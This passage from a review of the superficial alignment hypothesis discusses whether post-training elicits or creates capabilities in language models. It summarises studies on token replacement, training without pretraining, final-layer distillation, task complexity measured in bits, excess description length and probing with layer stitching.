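| Rare, but found with many attempts | A way to select and reinforce the successes | Elicitation |
| Reached only through a series of unlikely steps | Search, feedback on each step, tools or interaction | Creation |
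| Outside what the model can produce | New information or a different learning process | Creation, but not by reweighting alone |

The training method doesn't settle whether training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit existing abilities, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can pass on behaviour that the weaker model would never have produced. LIMO and s1 both used such solutions, so their small datasets don't prove that the abilities were already there. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the original Qwen model up to 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, but this did not match s1's accuracy. A majority vote misses any correct answer that the model gives less often than a wrong one, so this result doesn't show whether the original model could produce the correct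 answers.

Li and Liu acknowledge that the criterion is limited because accessible support depends on the budget and there is no single way to measure it. The same improvement could count as creation with a budget of a hundred attempts and as elicitation with a budget of a million.

### Can reinforcement learning pass the base model's limits?

The best evidence here for the elicitation side is the Qwen Pilot Team's token-replacement experiment, in which a base model matched a reinforcement-trained one after a few of its tokens were replaced with the trained model's. Most of the replacements were already among the base model's top choices. The experiment also supports the other side. Matching the more strongly trained model required replacing about 8% of tokens, or 80 in a solution of 1,000. If the base model had a 30% chance of making each of those choices correctly by itself, it would get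 all 80 right about once in 10⁴² attempts. The real odds are surely better because other routes may lead to the same answer, but a solution can be out of practical reach even when every step is plausible. This is the third case in Li and Liu's scheme.

To find out whether a base model can already solve a problem, researchers have to let it try many times, because a single attempt can be very misleading. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, tested the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on AIME 2024 and accepted correct answers in any format. The model averaged 7.3% on one attempt but solved 23.6% of the problems within five. A post-trained model that scored 20% on its first attempt would look far more capable, though it might not solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

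People who believe that reinforcement learning creates capabilities point out that checking an answer is often easier than demonstrating how to find it, so a model may discover strategies that no human showed it. Li and Liu accept that this can happen, but they attribute it to rewards combined with search, tools or other sources of new attempts, not to rewards alone. In their view, "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category for there to be one answer about whether it creates capabilities.

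### Reasoning models without pretraining

In a more radical test, Hassid and colleagues reasoned that if post-training only unlocks what a model learned in pretraining, a model with no pretraining should fail however much post-training it receives. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of four sizes, one with pretrained weights and one with random weights. The mathematics data had 3.2 million problems with solutions, and the programming data had 2.6 million. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens. A third version first received a brief pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount.

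The table gives their average scores on a single attempt. LiveCodeBench V5 is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024, 7B | AIME 2024, 14B | LiveCodeBench V5, 7B | LiveCodeBench V5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining only, lenient marking | 9.3% | 7.3% | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 42.7% | 41.7% | 44.4% | 51.0% |
| Brief pretraining, then fine-tuning | 50.7% | 57.7% | 52.3% | 53.9% |
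| Full pretraining, then fine-tuning | 67.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 60.3% |

Hassid and colleagues summarise the disadvantage of skipping pretraining as 8–20%, but it was larger on some tests, including a 24-point gap for the 7B model on AIME 2024. A model that had never seen ordinary text still solved over 40% of those problems. At 14B, the brief pretraining closed most of the remaining gap on AIME, which suggests that pretraining helped there mainly by giving the model a good starting point, but it made the smallest model slightly worse.

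These results refute the idea that a model can acquire advanced reasoning only from its own pretraining. They don't show that reasoning can arise without any pretraining, since the untrained models learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, reasoning models that could write them only because they had been pretrained. The results also don't show how a pretrained model learns from the same data, because it may only need to bring out an ability that a model starting from random weights has to build.

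The experiment also provides little evidence for or against LIMA's corollary. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, and nobody would expect a model with random weights to learn English from it, let alone mathematics. Hassid and colleagues show that a huge dataset can teach a model much of what it would otherwise learn in pretraining, which is compatible with a small dataset being enough after pretraining.

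The abilities were also narrow. Models trained on mathematics scored almost zero on programming, and models trained on programming scored almost zero on mathematics. This was true even of the fully pretrained models, although the 14B base model had solved 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems before its mathematics training. Narrow post-training can evidently suppress or perhaps erase an ability, as well as bring one out. Hassid and colleagues maintain that pretraining is still critical, partly because reinforcement learning requires a model that sometimes produces right answers.

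### Where pretraining ends

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gives a reason to think that some skills have to be learned early. He pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens, and tested them before any post-training. In one test, the models were given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked about a birth year. The best models were right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements.

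Allen-Zhu argues that it can be hard to teach such skills after pretraining, and advises developers to include reasoning examples from an early stage. The experiments show that ordinary pretraining can leave a basic skill missing, but they compare base models and don't measure how much post-training would help. Raghavendra and colleagues' multi-hop results suggest that later training can help at least with related skills. The case for learning early is stronger for facts. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes fine-tuning on small specialised collections as a highly inefficient way to add knowledge.

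If developers take Allen-Zhu's advice, the hypothesis becomes harder to interpret. In 2023 it contrasted pretraining on a vast body of ordinary text with fine-tuning on a small set of example answers. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training, in which they finish pretraining on selected, high-quality data that may include worked reasoning. If a developer trains a model on a million worked solutions in the last week of pretraining, the resulting skill supports LIMA's claim that capabilities come from pretraining, but if the same training happens a week later and is called fine-tuning, the skill counts against the claim.

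The amount of data no longer separates pretraining from post-training either. Hassid and colleagues note that post-training can now use hundreds of billions of tokens, as much as the whole pretraining of GPT-3. The training objective doesn't separate them, because supervised fine-tuning also predicts the next token. Researchers also disagree on the labels, with Allen-Zhu treating mid-training as a separate stage and Lambert counting it as post-training. Lambert reports that better post-training raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48, but under his definition some of that gain could have come from what others would call the end of pretraining.

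Li and Liu's criterion can avoid part of this problem because it compares a model before and after any stretch of training, whatever it is called. But the result depends on which earlier version of the model serves as the base. Fine-tuning might elicit a skill from a model after mid-training but not from the same model a few hundred billion training tokens earlier.

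## Measuring what post-training adds, 2025–2026

Li and Liu's criterion is based on what a model can do within a limited number of attempts. Other researchers have tried to measure how much of the change made by training fits into the model's final layer, how many bits it takes to describe that change, how much a model absorbs from its training data, and where in the network the change happens.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Retraining only the final layer of Olmo3-7B, an open model, produces poor scores on GSM8K, which suggests the gains from ordinary fine-tuning are more than superficial. But well under a megabyte of added information is enough to reach the best score researchers have found for its pretrained version, which suggests the gains are superficial.

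### What a new final layer can do

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, and its final layer uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues reasoned that changing only this layer can affect which words a model picks but not how it processes the text, so they defined superficial knowledge as whatever such a change can capture.

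To measure it, they trained only the final layer of the base model Llama-2, keeping the rest frozen, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the aligned model, Llama-2-chat, on the same text. This technique is called distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on outside examples could have taught the layer things that Llama-2-chat never learned.

| Test | 7B: base | 7B: new final layer | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: new final layer | 13B: chat |
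|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, most harmful rating | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new layer recovered all the measured safety gains, but on average only 58% of the gain on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. The GSM8K figure varied between models and was about 25% for Mistral-7B and 38% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

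One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new final layer, it worked through the problem in steps and found the right subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but added them incorrectly to get $894. Llama-2-chat gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues count the step-by-step layout as style and the addition as deeper knowledge. But the superficial part did more than change the appearance of the answers, since it nearly quadrupled the 7B model's accuracy.

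The definition also depends on where a change happens, not on its size. All of the roughly 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B's final layer can change without the result counting as deep. A tiny adjustment to an earlier layer would count as deep if changing the final layer could not reproduce its effect.

### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information someone would have to add to a model to reach a given score. They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. In GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, the outputs are answers, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

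score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p.

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min {length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}.

A program that solved 90% of GSM8K problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a model's weights, θ, it may need only a few lines. C(T_δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ to reach a score of δ on the task. A model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b.

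The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks are hard to program from scratch but easy to program with the help of a pretrained model. Formally, these tasks have a high C(T_δ), and the model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them for a relatively small b and a relatively high δ.

This gives the separate arguments for the hypothesis a common unit:

- If a few examples are enough, the program contains those examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
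- If a few changed parameters are enough, the program contains their values, usually at 16 bits each.
- If a prompt is enough, as in URIAL, the program contains the prompt.

The researchers use the model to compress examples and prompts. A token to which the model gives probability q takes up −log₂ q bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Text to which the model gives high probability therefore adds very little to the program's length. That length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries.

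Measuring updates in bits makes claims about small changes easier to judge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits and 10,000 take up 160,000. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning update for the small model SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits even if compressed to one bit per weight. That is about a hundred times the size of their GSM8K training data.

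### Half a kilobyte for grade-school mathematics

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. The table shows results for some of the programs.

| Model | Program length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
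| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 5 million bits (about 625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B, pretrained | 5×10¹⁰ bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B, post-trained | about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) | close to 82.8% |

The 4,358-bit result is the study's best evidence for the hypothesis. The shortest programs were generally prompts, and the script for a prompting method takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, the compressed prompt itself took up only about 650 bits, or 80 bytes. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must already have had most of the ability. The ability came from training, since a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights never scored above 1.1% with any program the researchers tried.

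The pretrained SmolLM3's accuracy levelled off only at about 5×10¹⁰ bits, but this figure is probably far too high. It roughly equals the size of the model (3 billion weights at 16 bits each), so the best program apparently stored a complete set of new weights. Those weights came from fine-tuning on data that takes up about 3×10⁷ bits, by the study's estimate. A program that stored the data and repeated the fine-tuning should get the same result at less than a thousandth of the length.

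Post-trained models gained little from programs longer than 10⁴ bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. This fits the curves well, but post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Either the researchers missed a better program for the pretrained version, or later training added something that version lacked.

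The comparison cannot settle which, partly because the developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included GSM8K training data in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the effect. Post-training was also not the only difference, because the pretrained checkpoints they compared came from before mid-training, in which SmolLM3 processed another 3.2 trillion tokens.

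### Replies to critics and the limits of the measure

Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that scores keep rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond with the target score in their definition. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% with 151 kilobytes of information, even if a much higher score would take far more. This answers the objection but not the finding that models kept making fewer reasoning errors after they had learned the format, because the restated hypothesis no longer mentions format.

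They also tested Chen and colleagues' method on Olmo3-7B. Retraining the final layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single linear layer can extract it. This objection is fair, since the choice of the final layer is arbitrary.

Dropping "format" makes the hypothesis measurable but changes the claim. A 500-byte program that led a model to reason in a new way would now count as superficial, while a house style that took a gigabyte to specify would not, which is the reverse of what LIMA's original wording implies.

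The length of a program also doesn't account for the time and compute needed to find and run it. A short script could train a model on a few thousand problems by reinforcement learning for months. The resulting skill would count as superficial under this definition, even if the model could not have produced the solutions beforehand in any practical number of attempts. A skill that is superficial in this sense may therefore take far more time and compute than LIMA suggested alignment would need.

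The hypothesis in this form is easier to support than to refute. No algorithm can calculate task complexity in general, so researchers can only find programs that work and report their length as an upper bound. Finding a short program shows that the model needs little added information, but failing to find one does not show that it needs more. It is also hard to prove that a task would require a long program without the model, so that half of the claim rests on plausibility. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold for "short" or "high performance", so they report the whole trade-off between program length and performance. People who accept those results could therefore still disagree about whether the adaptation was superficial.

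### Counting what a model absorbs

Task complexity concerns the least information that could be enough for a task, whereas *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much useful information a model takes in during an actual fine-tuning run. Jan Leike co-wrote both this paper and OpenAI's 2022 post about "unlocking" GPT-3's abilities.

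They imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the answers in a training set. Both have the same model and the questions. Alice compresses each answer using the model's current predictions, Bob decodes it, and both then train their copies on it in the same way. A surprising answer takes many bits to send and a predictable one takes few. Once training is over, they subtract the number of bits that the final model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference is the excess description length:

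EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on test examples. The loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

Suppose two models each train on four examples. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 1/16 (a loss of 4 bits) and finish by giving it 1/2 (a loss of 1 bit).

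| | Loss on example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3+0+0+0 = 3 bits |
| Slow learner | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3+3+2+0 = 8 bits |

If a fast learner and a slow learner improve by the same amount, tests before and after training would not distinguish them, but the slow learner took in more information. The fast learner may only have needed to learn what kind of answer people wanted. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which could be correctly answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". If a model can already produce all three, one example can show it which kind to give. If the training answers are random, the expected EDL is zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

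Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to show a small total EDL relative to the improvement, with the average EDL per example falling as examples are added. When a model learns a new skill, this average may rise at first, because early examples help little until the model has seen most of the skill's parts. In experiments they preview in the paper, first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, made later training look like elicitation and cut the information thresholds 10- to 100-fold. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what a model already knows.

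The measure can also help separate format from capability, which task complexity cannot do. Suppose every training answer is "The answer is" followed by a number. The model soon learns the opening words, but it has to calculate the number. If researchers score every token, the opening words cause an early burst of learning that quickly fades, which could look like elicitation even if the model cannot do the calculation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. If the average EDL still rises as the training set grows, the model is probably learning a new capability.

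These patterns come partly from deliberately simple mathematical models, and real training may mix them. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate could change the result. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, where the argument over elicitation and creation is most active.

### How a represented fact reaches the answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did this almost perfectly in every base model, but some of the models' own answers were poor.

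The study scores answers with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two categories. A score of zero means the judge does no better than chance, a negative score means the judge tends to swap the categories, and the maximum in this study was 4.54. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.88, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to the maximum. OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already scored the maximum, so post-training could not raise their scores.

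To find where the repair happened, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other, a technique called stitching. Apertus and OLMo 2 still judged negated statements well when the first 8 of their 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but not when the first 16 came from the base model. The repair therefore depended heavily on layers 9 to 16, well before the model produces its answer.

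A second technique, patching, copies internal states from one version of a model into the other at chosen tokens. The model prepares its answer at the tokens after the statement, and copying the fine-tuned model's layer 16 states there repaired both base models. Copying the states at the statement itself did little in Apertus and helped only partly in OLMo 2. By this layer, the base and fine-tuned models differed mainly in how they used the statement to form an answer.

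Post-training could also make a judgment worse. When models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the post-trained version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. In Apertus, the change depended on even earlier layers. On textbook summaries, replacing the fine-tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's was enough to restore the base model's performance. This task is weaker evidence about knowledge from pretraining, because the texts themselves contained enough clues for classifiers that used only word frequencies to match or beat the probes.

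Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. On new news articles, d′ reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 after training with random labels. On chat messages, however, the model trained on correct labels scored −0.58, because the signs of AI writing in news are misleading there. Probe results on the text tokens changed little, so the training had mostly taught the model to use information it already represented.

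These findings support the version of the hypothesis in which pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training changes how a model uses it. The results for negated statements are the best evidence, because probes could detect the truth before post-training even though the model's answers often did not reflect it.

These results count against the view that post-training teaches only formats. The scores for negated statements compare the probabilities of "True" and "False", so the format is the same before and after training, yet the answers became far more accurate. The change was also not confined to the final layer, since probes at the token where the model forms its answer could detect whether the statement was true. A new final layer might still have been able to imitate the change.

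Post-training can also change how a model represents the text. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never produced more than 23%, so the effect may vary by model.
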